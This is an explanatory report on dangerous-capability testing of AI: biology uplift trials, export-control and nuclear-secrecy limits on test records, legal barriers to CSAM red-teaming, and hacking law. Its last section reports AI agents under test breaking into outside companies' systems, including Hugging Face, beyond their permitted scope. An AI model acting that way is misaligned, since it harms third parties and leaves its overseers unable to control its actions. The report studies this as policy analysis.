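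Even for the harmless virus, success meant only that a sample contained enough copies of the virus's genetic material. Staff did not measure whether the virus could infect anything. After the trial, but before learning who was in which group, the researchers lowered the required number of copies to a fifth of the original because they had given participants too little DNA to meet the original requirement. The change applied equally to both groups, so it should not favor either, but it shows that the success rate depends partly on the threshold the researchers chose.

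An attacker would also need abilities that no trial of laboratory skills can measure. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* identifies three technical barriers that currently make an attack by a lone individual very unlikely. The attacker has to identify a virus that could cause an epidemic, learn to make it, and manage the whole operation. Active Site tested part of the second barrier, learning to make the virus.

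### Why a computer-only study found much more uplift

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested many of the same models at about the same time and found a very different result. On biology questions and coding tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had attempted four of the eight task sets, and novices with AI outperformed them on three.

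The study's ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, so each person's results could be compared with their own. This makes a small group more informative, though ten people are still few. The 47 participants with a technical background each worked under one condition, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

The fourfold figure warrants some caution. Participants knew when they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. The researchers could not rule out that some people secretly used a chatbot, and a few participants found questions from two of the sets online. In a long virology task, the researchers gave every participant the published paper that described the method, which probably reduced the measured uplift because AI could not help anyone find that paper.

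None of this seems likely to explain the whole gap between the two studies. One ratio compares correct answers and the other compares completed experiments, and someone can copy a correct answer from a chatbot without understanding it. In the laboratory, that person has to notice when the advice doesn't fit what is in the dish and ask a better question. Even on the computer, novices used the models poorly, since the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, although that is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with a cell culture.

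### Smaller pilots and harmless designs

Before Active Site's trial, the few published studies of hands-on laboratory work were short, involved ten people or fewer, or both. In the study that Los Alamos National Laboratory funded, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten novices tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the protein the body turns into insulin. Novices with AI appeared to do somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

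A small pilot is unlikely to produce a statistically significant result. If four of five people succeed with AI and only one of five succeeds without it, the effect looks large, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in AI's favor about one time in ten. Pilots can still show whether the instructions make sense and the equipment works. They can also help planners estimate how many people will succeed, although Active Site's pilot work led it to expect far too many successes.

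Harmless stand-ins can also show whether an AI system's designs work. For example, to estimate how often redesigned toxins keep their function, researchers could redesign harmless proteins with the same software, make them and count how many still work. The result would apply to toxins only if the software handled both kinds of protein about equally well.

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute ran this sort of check on whole viruses. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*, they trained AI models on large collections of DNA, then on a small virus that infects only bacteria and on thousands of its relatives. They built 285 of the models' designs. Sixteen (5.6%) worked, and some of these multiplied faster than the natural virus.

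Applying that 5.6% success rate to other designs requires a good reason. The blogger eukaryote (2026) argued in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* that the designs were not really new, and compared the system to a language model that has studied many copies of one poem and produces a very similar one. The working viruses were close relatives of natural ones, but the system did more than copy, because one virus contained a protein that came from a more distant relative and that human engineers had previously failed to make work. The success rate could be much lower for a software-designed toxin that resembles nothing in nature.

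### Results that arrive after the models have changed

Active Site gave participants new models as companies released them, but some arrived too late for most of the eight-week trial. GPT-5 became available on August 7, when the trial was more than half over, and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before it ended. By the time the results appeared on February 18, 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, so the results described models that customers had largely stopped using.

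METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and continuing to use quick benchmarks for each new model in between. The trials would show what a given benchmark score means in practice. If models with a certain score gave novices little help in the laboratory, a developer would have some grounds for releasing another model with a similar score. METR acknowledges that this works only if the developer can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result, which rules out models with published weights. It also suggests a continuous trial, in which new participants join as companies release new models.

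As of early December 2026, no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans worked with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND to reexamine the conversations Active Site's participants had with chatbots. They found that the participants' models had often given incorrect advice and that 2026 models were more accurate.

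Anthropic has published results for a 2026 model from a 33-person trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. The trial tested the plans only on paper. Participants with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but the graders did not consider even the best plan fully workable. These findings suggest that the AI's advice has improved since Active Site's trial, but they do not show that a novice could carry it out.

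### Does the lack of a clear effect reassure?

Those who find the trial reassuring can point to the size of the effects it excluded. For the core tasks, the 95% confidence interval on the difference between the groups ran from 9.9 percentage points in favor of the internet to 6.9 points in favor of AI. That is well short of a 15-point gain, which METR gives as an example of a future result that would have clearer implications for policy. The trial was therefore large enough to show that mid-2025 models did not help these novices that much, though it could not exclude a doubling of the success rate, which would have been a gain of only 6.6 points. The result also surprised most of the specialists, and several lowered their estimates of the risk.

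The opposing view is that the trial underestimates what people will be able to do with AI, because novices may get better at asking questions and other companies may build tools that make the models easier to use. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. This objection is sound, but it applies to any trial with ordinary people and doesn't establish how large the underestimate is. In the trial, heavier users of AI were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, which is some evidence that practice alone would not have helped much with those models.

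Whether better models would help novices more depends on why these models did not. One explanation is that the work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing something or watching someone else do it. This fits the finding that both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any chatbot. If this explanation is right, models that give better written advice will not help novices much more. The other explanation is that the advice was wrong, which a better model could correct. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, describes models that would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

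The results for individual tasks favor the second explanation. Cell culture depends on manual skill and trained observation, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and AI seemed to help. Cloning required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA, which depends largely on information, and the AI group did no better than the internet group. If tacit knowledge had been the main obstacle, the results would probably have been roughly the reverse. The analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues also supports the second explanation. The trial therefore probably recorded mistakes that newer models make less often, which makes it weak evidence about current models.

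There is also disagreement about which number matters. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials needed to make a harmful biological agent, and they argue that access to information changes little while those barriers remain. Five people in the internet group completed the core tasks in eight weeks, which suggests that the skills may be less rare than those estimates imply, at least when someone else provides the laboratory. Success was also concentrated in a few people. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, only about 2% of the internet group would have managed both, but 6.6% did. An average over all participants may therefore be a poor guide to what the unusually capable people, who would be most dangerous, could do.

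Even a low success rate would matter if many people tried. A thousand attempts at 6.6% would produce about 66 successes without any help from AI. Commenting on a copy of Righetti's essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked what it would mean if both groups in the ideal test had high success rates. The reply was that this would be bad news, but AI would not be the cause, so adding safeguards to models would probably not reduce the danger. Suppliers of DNA and laboratory equipment could then do more to reduce it than AI developers could.

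## When are a test's own questions and results illegal or controlled?

Replacing a dangerous virus with a harmless one addresses the laws on dangerous material, but every evaluation also produces a record of questions, answers and scores, and sometimes pictures. Several laws restrict that record even when the test involves no laboratory work. US export rules limit which foreign colleagues may read about making a biological weapon. Atomic secrecy law keeps weapon designs from nearly everyone, including Americans. Someone who tests whether an image generator will produce a sexual picture of a child may commit a serious crime if it does.

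### Exporting information without leaving the office

Two agencies control exports of sensitive biological information from the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses ("dual-use"). The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items, including biological agents designed or modified for military use.

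*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that an AI evaluation can produce information controlled under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) or the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Unpublished instructions for producing Nipah virus or the toxin ricin could fall under the EAR, while a method for turning anthrax spores into a weapon could fall under the ITAR. Willfully violating either set of rules can bring up to 20 years in prison.

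Under the US "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. An American in Washington who emails controlled test results to a British colleague in California has made an export to Britain. The rule does not apply to foreigners with permanent residence in the United States, whom both the EAR and the ITAR treat as US persons. For everyone else, the EAR use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the ITAR also count past citizenships. British and EU export laws mostly apply when information leaves the country or the bloc, so an evaluator in London can usually show a result to a foreign colleague there.

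Both US regimes exclude information that is already public, so a tester may show anyone a journal article about anthrax. The EAR also exclude "fundamental research", but only if scientists would ordinarily publish the results and have not accepted secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. AI evaluators nearly always accept such secrecy, because developers keep test results confidential to protect their business and to avoid giving instructions to attackers. That confidentiality brings the results under export control. Under the EAR, a company could in principle free a result from control by posting it online, but that would make a dangerous result available to attackers. The State Department holds that nobody may publish ITAR-controlled data without approval.

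Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a model trained only on public documents could still produce controlled information, because it can combine public facts into something that no single source contains. This is plausible, but hard to apply to an actual answer. The EAR control information that is necessary for making ricin, so they don't cover a wrong recipe. But someone has to decide whether the recipe is wrong, and the best judge may be a foreign specialist to whom the company cannot show it without a license.

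The EAR also requires US persons, wherever they are, to get authorization for any service they know "may assist or benefit" the design or production of biological weapons. Read literally, this might include persuading a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for use as a weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues think a good-faith test should not count, since it is meant to prevent weapons and produces none. That seems the better reading, and a prosecution seems unlikely. But as of December 2025, when they wrote, BIS had not confirmed that reading, and a cautious company lawyer could reasonably advise against relying on it.

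### What three testers may see

Suppose a company in San Francisco hires an American, a Briton and a Brazilian to test what information a new model can provide about biological weapons. Neither foreigner is a permanent resident of the United States. Britain, but not Brazil, belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members work together against the spread of chemical and biological weapons.

| What the test produces | American | British | Brazilian |
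|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of published papers | May see it | May see it | May see it |
| Confidential instructions for making ricin (EAR) | May see it | Usually needs no license | Usually needs a BIS license |
| Confidential method for weaponizing anthrax (ITAR) | May see it | Needs DDTC authorization | Needs DDTC authorization |

The Brazilian can write questions from published papers and her own knowledge, because telling the company something is not an export from the United States. But if she is at the keyboard when the model answers, the company may be exporting whatever appears on her screen. It could have the American type her questions and keep the answers from her, but then she couldn't follow up on a surprising reply.

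The Briton can normally read the answer about ricin. He has to stop reading if the model moves on to weaponized anthrax, and nobody can be sure in advance when it will. The ITAR contain exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia, but these don't cover controlled information about biological agents, so he and the Brazilian both need DDTC's permission to see it. A Chinese colleague would almost certainly be refused, because the State Department's policy is to deny such requests for China.

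A first license from either agency can take a month or more, and the evaluation may be over by then. Apollo Research and the UK institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both agencies can issue authorizations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people, which would solve the problem for a team whose members rarely change. These authorizations work less well for discoveries, because they cover specified information and tests are partly meant to find abilities that nobody thought to specify.

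An exception also covers foreign government agencies that work with the United States or its allies on biodefense or on stopping the spread of weapons. The Brazilian could qualify if she worked for such an agency and used the information only for official purposes. The exception applies only to EAR-controlled information, so she would still need DDTC's permission to read about the anthrax.

The simplest solution is to use only US persons, but how much this weakens a test depends on who is excluded. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the study of redesigned toxins and DNA screening had authors at institutions in the United States, Switzerland and Britain. All three countries are in the Australia Group, so the EAR would probably not have required licenses for most of what a team of those nationalities shared. For Western teams, the ITAR are the larger obstacle. It is unclear how often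 either set of rules has weakened a real test, because their article doesn't identify any evaluation that a company canceled or cut back. Its main evidence that the problem occurs in practice is a complaint from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's request to the White House

In a letter of October 27, 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to remove "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" (Lehane, 2025). The request came near the end of the letter, which was mostly about electricity and manufacturing. He wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls to give general authorizations for exports and deemed exports connected with AI safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, or confirm that companies did not need them. Companies could then share results with "vetted personnel"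 without applying for a license each time.

Neither agency appears to have publicly granted the request by early December 2026. Individual licenses are normally confidential, so some developers may already have their own.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose a narrower change, which would begin with guidance from the agencies. In it, the agencies would explain which licenses suit an evaluation, commit to a decision by a fixed deadline, and confirm that testing does not break the rule on assisting weapons work. They would then create exceptions for approved organizations that screen their staff, keep records for the government and accept audits. Foreigners would qualify only if they were from specified low-risk countries. OpenAI's version would be quicker to use, but its letter does not specify who would vet testers. If each company vetted its own testers, the government would rely on the judgment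 of businesses that want to release their models quickly.

A broad exemption could also remove a reason to test. If a public chatbot gives controlled information to a foreign customer, its developer may be responsible for an illegal export. That risk gives companies a reason to check before release whether their models reveal such information, so an exemption should cover testing but not the released product.

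### Information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of information called "restricted data", and the 1954 act that replaced it kept the category. Restricted data covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy. Even Americans may see this information only if they have the right security clearance and an official need for it.

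Lawyers call restricted data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. Most other government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. The government has long held that restricted data is born secret even when private citizens work it out for themselves. By that reasoning, a correct and still-secret detail in a chatbot's answer would be restricted data as soon as it appeared.

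The courts have never settled whether the government can apply this rule to private citizens. In 1979 it sued the American magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere and before any appeals court had ruled on the question.

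A private tester would have some protection because the main criminal penalties depend on the person's state of mind. Someone who discloses restricted data with reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help another country can face up to ten years in prison, or up to life if they intend that result. A company testing a model to prevent proliferation would have a good defense, though it might have to make that defense in court.

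Even a company willing to take that chance would struggle to write a good test. A sufficiently precise question can reveal a secret, and the correct answer certainly would. Without an answer key, testers who lack clearances cannot tell whether a design described by a chatbot would work. Retired weapons scientists could tell, but they are still bound by secrecy. The Department of Energy also has a "no comment" policy that bars people with access to classified information from confirming or denying the accuracy of what appears in public, so they could not mark a chatbot's answer right or wrong.

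Scores cause a similar problem. If government experts told a developer that its model had answered question 12 perfectly, and the developer had a transcript, it would then have a verified secret on an ordinary office computer. The experts can safely report only general results, which may be too vague to show engineers what to fix.

Anthropic avoided some of these problems by sending the model to people who already knew the secrets. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains US nuclear warheads, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret setting in April 2024, as Axios reported that November. NNSA's specialists could ask questions that Anthropic's staff were not allowed to see. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 system card for Claude 4 that NNSA shared only high-level measurements and guidance, and that the company did not publish the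 results. CAISI's later agreements to test other developers' models in classified settings offer a similar route.

The partners then turned secret knowledge into a form that ordinary engineers could use. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. The list was controlled but not classified. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations in a test on artificial examples and had not flagged any harmless ones.

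These figures measure how well the classifier recognizes the kinds of conversation on NNSA's list, not whether Claude could help someone design a weapon. A perfect record on harmless examples means little if there were few of them. With 100 examples, for example, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. Anthropic acknowledged that in live use the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about Middle East news.

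Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the large AI companies, raised a deeper objection in *WIRED* in October 2025. She argued that if Claude's training data contained no sensitive nuclear information, a reassuring result would show only that the model lacked the information, not that NNSA had asked the right questions. Why the model lacked the information may not matter much for deciding whether to release it, but it matters a great deal if developers reuse the questions on a later model that was trained on more information or can reason better. Outsiders cannot judge whether the questions were good enough because the questions and detailed results are secret.

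### Pictures that are illegal to make

A developer can hand a test involving nuclear secrets to officials who may lawfully see the answers, but American developers have no established equivalent for checking whether an image model produces child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that no federal law protects companies or researchers who run such tests. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, is the only group with federal authorization to handle this material.

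Federal law forbids making or possessing sexual images of real children. It also covers images altered to show an identifiable child, and computer-generated images that a viewer could not distinguish from a photograph of a real child. A separate law covers obscene images of children, including drawings. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on "virtual" images made without real children, so, as Pfefferkorn (2024) writes in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, the US Constitution protects some AI-generated material but not the rest. This distinction is little help to testers because they would not know which kind of image they were making until they had made it.

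The law on possession provides a defense for people who have fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. A useful test would quickly exceed that limit. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. If the model failed once in 1,000 attempts, the same test would produce about 30 illegal images.

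A company could face legal risk both for testing a model too thoroughly and for releasing one it had not tested enough. According to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a generative model's provider can be at legal risk for what its users make, and the risk may depend on the type of image, the provider's moderation policies and the model's intended purpose.

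*January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how people used xAI's chatbot Grok to generate CSAM and sexual images of adults without their consent on a mass scale, which led to investigations abroad. In an essay quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, responded that companies should test their models more rigorously, but that the law deters them because it does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. The law explains at most part of what happened with Grok. Other American developers worked under the same statutes without a scandal on that scale, so xAI's own safeguards probably mattered more.

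### What developers check instead

Because a direct test is so risky, developers look for warning signs in lawful material. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, suggests treating a model as capable of producing CSAM if it can depict both children and adult nudity. A developer can check for each ability separately without making anything illegal. It can also try to keep one of the subjects out of the training data so that the model can't combine them.

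This check can make a model look worse than it is. A general-purpose model may have both abilities but also have filters that reliably stop it from combining them, and the check doesn't test the filters. Clearing a dangerous model is a more serious error. An international research team that includes Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University has been investigating this with harmless pictures. Even after the team automatically removed about 94% of the training images that showed a particular subject, such as children, the model could still combine that subject with something else, such as by producing a picture of a child wearing glasses.

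The result is preliminary, and a picture of a child in glasses is a stand-in that may not predict how a model handles other combinations. The result may also reflect the filter more than the model, because removing 94% of a million images leaves 60,000, which is plenty for a model to learn from. But a developer filtering very large collections of images will probably miss some too, so a company that has cleaned its training data still has good reason to doubt that its model is safe.

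Developers can get more direct evidence through organizations that are legally allowed to store and review abuse images, but this is slow. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that when one of Thorn's models performs badly, his team has to wait for such a partner to report back. Thorn would do more testing of AI models if it were clear which parts of the work were legally risky. Thorn specializes in child protection, so an ordinary software company is likely to be at least as cautious.

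Few companies publicly discuss red teaming for CSAM, possibly because describing a test in detail could mean admitting to a crime. It is therefore difficult to know what the large developers do. Several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, promised in 2024 to follow a set of principles from Thorn that include this kind of testing. Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts do this work, but did not describe their methods.

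### Britain's defense for authorized testers

Britain has gone further toward making direct tests lawful. The UK government acknowledged in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that existing law blocked companies from testing whether AI could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who had not consented, or at least exposed them to significant legal risk if they did. British law already gives a defense to someone who has to make an indecent image of a child to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but a company might have to prove that defense in court after being charged. Lord Hanson, the minister who presented the new measure to the House of Lords, said testers faced "significant legal jeopardy", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*.

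The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on April 29, allows ministers to create a defense for people they have authorized in advance. Section 111 covers testing whether a technology could produce illegal material and investigating whether someone has built or adapted it to do so. An authorized charity could therefore examine a model that offenders were already sharing. The offenses the defense can cover include possessing written guidance on abusing children, so it could protect people who test chatbots as well as image generators. They don't include possessing information useful to terrorists, so a tester whose chatbot produced bomb-making instructions would have to rely on the separate defense of reasonable excuse for that offense.

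The Act leaves most of the details to regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The regulations can:

- attach conditions to each authorization;
- charge fees to cover the government's costs;
- allow ministers to suspend or withdraw permission;
- make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions.

Once the regulations exist, ministers can approve individual testers without another vote. The government justified this by saying that technical requirements would change quickly and that delays in approving testers could leave dangerous software unexamined.

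The UK government said in its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, that possible testers include AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images online. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that a group of experts would work to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support the testers, who could find the images distressing.

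The power to make the regulations took effect on June 29, two months after Royal Assent, under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Ministers do not appear to have used it by early December, so a British developer that tests for CSAM still has only the older defense. The Act also creates a crime of making, possessing or supplying an AI model made or adapted to generate such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That crime was not yet in force in late August. The UK government says in its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) that the measure is aimed at offenders and will not criminalize AI developers.

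Companies will not have to use the system even when it is running. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the measure but wanted testing to be mandatory. Her concern is reasonable, because the developers most likely to apply for permission are those that already take the problem seriously. An authorized charity could examine some of the other developers' models if it could get access to them.

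### Could an offender pose as a tester?

American reformers have suggested several ways to protect testers, all of which have to account for offenders who claim to be testers. Someone caught with illegal images could say they came from a safety test. A more careful offender might set up a small company or look for a job on a testing team.

Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. An offender working alone at home could not then use testing as an excuse. The limit would do less to stop an offender who got hired. It would also exclude academics and other independent researchers unless a company agreed to take them on, so companies could decide who was allowed to look for faults in their models.

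In OpenAI's letter, Lehane asked the Department of Justice to give "responsible AI companies" immunity for child-safety testing under strict containment, provided that the department's Child Exploitation and Obscenity Section or a reputable organization such as NCMEC first approved the procedure. Outside approval would make it harder to disguise a crime as research, because investigators could compare what someone had done with what the plan allowed. The letter did not define a responsible company, and the department does not appear to have announced any such immunity.

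The British system combines both ideas, since ministers choose the testers and can also set the conditions. This is probably the strongest protection against impostors, because a person without an authorization could not use the defense. However, officials would have a great deal of work examining each applicant and checking that testers follow the rules, and a small research group may not be able to afford the fees.

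Testers in the United States are also subject to two levels of criminal law, state and federal. Several states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their laws against possessing CSAM, but testers there could still be convicted under the stricter federal laws. If the Department of Justice promised not to prosecute testers, as it did for good-faith security researchers in 2022, state prosecutors would not have to honor the promise, and a later administration could withdraw it. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn doubts that this would work for more than a few.

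Riana Pfefferkorn considers a short, narrow federal law protecting testers the best solution. Congress could write it to override conflicting state laws, and no administration could cancel it alone. Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* page records that she was still calling on Congress to hold hearings on the idea in January 2026, and no such law appears to have passed since. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed unanimously that month in response to the Grok scandal, deals with protection and accountability for AI-enabled sexual exploitation. Another Senate proposal, the PROACTIV AI Data Act of 2025, deals with finding known abuse images in training data, but finding them would not show a developer what its finished model can produce.

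Part of the difficulty is political. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Congress see legal protection for testers as a favor to large technology companies they think deserve punishment. A narrow law could answer some of that criticism by protecting only the test itself, leaving a company liable for releasing a model it knew to be unsafe.

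## May a hacking test touch the live internet?

Whether a hacking test is lawful depends mainly on whose computers the model enters and whether the owners agreed. The test's output is rarely illegal in itself. A developer may attack its own machines, but in the summer of 2026, models under test broke into the computers of companies that did not know about the tests. Lawyers are still arguing over who is responsible.

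### What counts as authorization

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its central offense applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information (quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2021). The act covers nearly every computer connected to the internet, and victims can sue under it if their losses are large enough.

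In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA's ban on exceeding authorized access. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court ruled 6–3 that this did not violate the CFAA. As the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains, someone who is allowed to obtain information for one purpose does not break this law by obtaining it for another. Justice Barrett's opinion, quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*, describes a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system or an area within it.

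According to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, the Court did not decide what counts as a gate, although Orin Kerr, a law professor at Berkeley, had urged the justices to count only technical barriers, such as a password. A model clearly passes a gate if it logs in with a stranger's leaked password, and it passes none if it reads a public web page. The answer is less certain when anyone can open a site but its terms forbid automated visitors.

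Good intentions presumably do not give a tester access that the tester otherwise lacks, since a corrupt purpose does not take away access that an officer already has.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also depends on permission. Under section 1, a person commits a crime by making a computer perform any function with intent to access programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized, even if the attempt fails or yields nothing. Access is authorized only if the person is entitled to control it or has consent from someone who is. Neither country's statute has a general exception for safety research, so even well-meaning independent researchers need permission or some other protection.

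### What a penetration-test contract can permit

In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to attack its own network. The contract lists the systems they may attack, the dates, the permitted methods and whom to call if something goes wrong. Someone with authority over the systems signs it, which makes the intrusion lawful even if the testers use an AI model.

A signed authorization covers only what the signer has the authority to permit. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two professional security testers inside a county courthouse. The state's court administration had hired them to test security there, but the sheriff argued that the state could not authorize anyone to break into a county building. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. Testers can more easily get permission from the wrong party when the target is a computer network, because one company's systems run on machines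 and software that belong to many others.

Suppose the electricity company from the earlier example signs a contract that lets a model attack its network. The model could quickly need permission from other people:

| What the model does | Whose permission it needs |
|---|---|
| Breaks into a server the company owns | The company's |
| Breaks into a server the company rents | The company's, within limits set by the server's owner |
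| Enters a supplier's maintenance system | The supplier's |
| Opens an employee's personal email | The employee's, and it must stay within the email provider's terms |
| Publishes harmful software that strangers may install | That of everyone who installs it |

The company can approve the first action on its own, but nobody could get permission for the last. The contract can require the company to pay the testers' legal costs if a supplier sues, but that does not amount to the supplier's consent. Human testers can read the list of permitted systems and stop before going beyond it. A model may go beyond it within seconds, either because nobody gave it the list or because it pursues the task despite the list.

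### Who is responsible when a model leaves the agreed scope?

A person who knowingly used a previously unknown flaw to enter another organization's systems would certainly commit a crime, as Alston & Bird (2026) point out. The law is less clear when an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, does the same. The agent cannot be prosecuted, so a court would have to decide what the people who ran it intended.

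The developer's best defense is that nobody intended the access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But malice is not the legal test, and someone who breaks in out of curiosity still violates the CFAA. OpenAI's attempt to keep its agents off the internet helps it more, because that is hard to reconcile with intending them to enter a particular company's servers.

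In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI anyway, and how its case differed from that of the Morris worm. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled many of them. He had not meant to do damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, cites Morris's case as support for holding a company liable.

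The comparison is weaker than it looks because Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the access but not the damage. His conviction therefore supports punishing people for damage they didn't intend, but it is a poor precedent for punishing them for an intrusion they had tried to prevent.

Cohen and colleagues rely more heavily on recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. One part of the CFAA covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue that a company might be reckless if it switched off a powerful model's safeguards, told it to exploit software flaws and left it some connection to the outside. That could plausibly count as recklessness about damage, but the provision also requires intentional access,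 so a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that knowingly risking an intrusion amounts to intending one. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but they would want evidence that managers had avoided finding out.

The firm advises companies to record why they removed each safeguard, what containment they relied on and who approved it. This is sensible, though such a record could also hurt a company. A memo that identifies the risk and explains the precautions is evidence of care, but if the precautions turn out to be missing, it also proves that the company knew about the risk.

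British prosecutors would face a similar difficulty. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent, and suggests that the law may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that causes harm. Section 3 does cover recklessness about damaging a computer, but only when the person knows that what they are doing is unauthorized.

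A recent American ruling addresses who "accesses" a computer when software does the work. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering California, ruled in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over Perplexity's shopping agent. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims because the customer who instructed the agent, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The agent worked through the customer's own machine, and the judges said the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy or one whose maker's servers contacted the website directly.

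A developer testing its own model is in a worse position than Perplexity because there is no customer between it and the victim, and the agent usually runs on the developer's servers. The ruling therefore makes it easier to argue that the developer accessed the victim's computer, but not that it did so intentionally. The ruling was also a preliminary decision about Amazon's chances of winning, so the final outcome could differ.

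Negligence fits these accidents better than criminal law does. A victim would have to show that the tester failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable, but not that anyone intended an intrusion. But the CFAA's right to sue excludes claims for negligently designed software, so the victim would have to sue under state law, and many states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. The victim must also want to sue, and Hugging Face indicated that it would not, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

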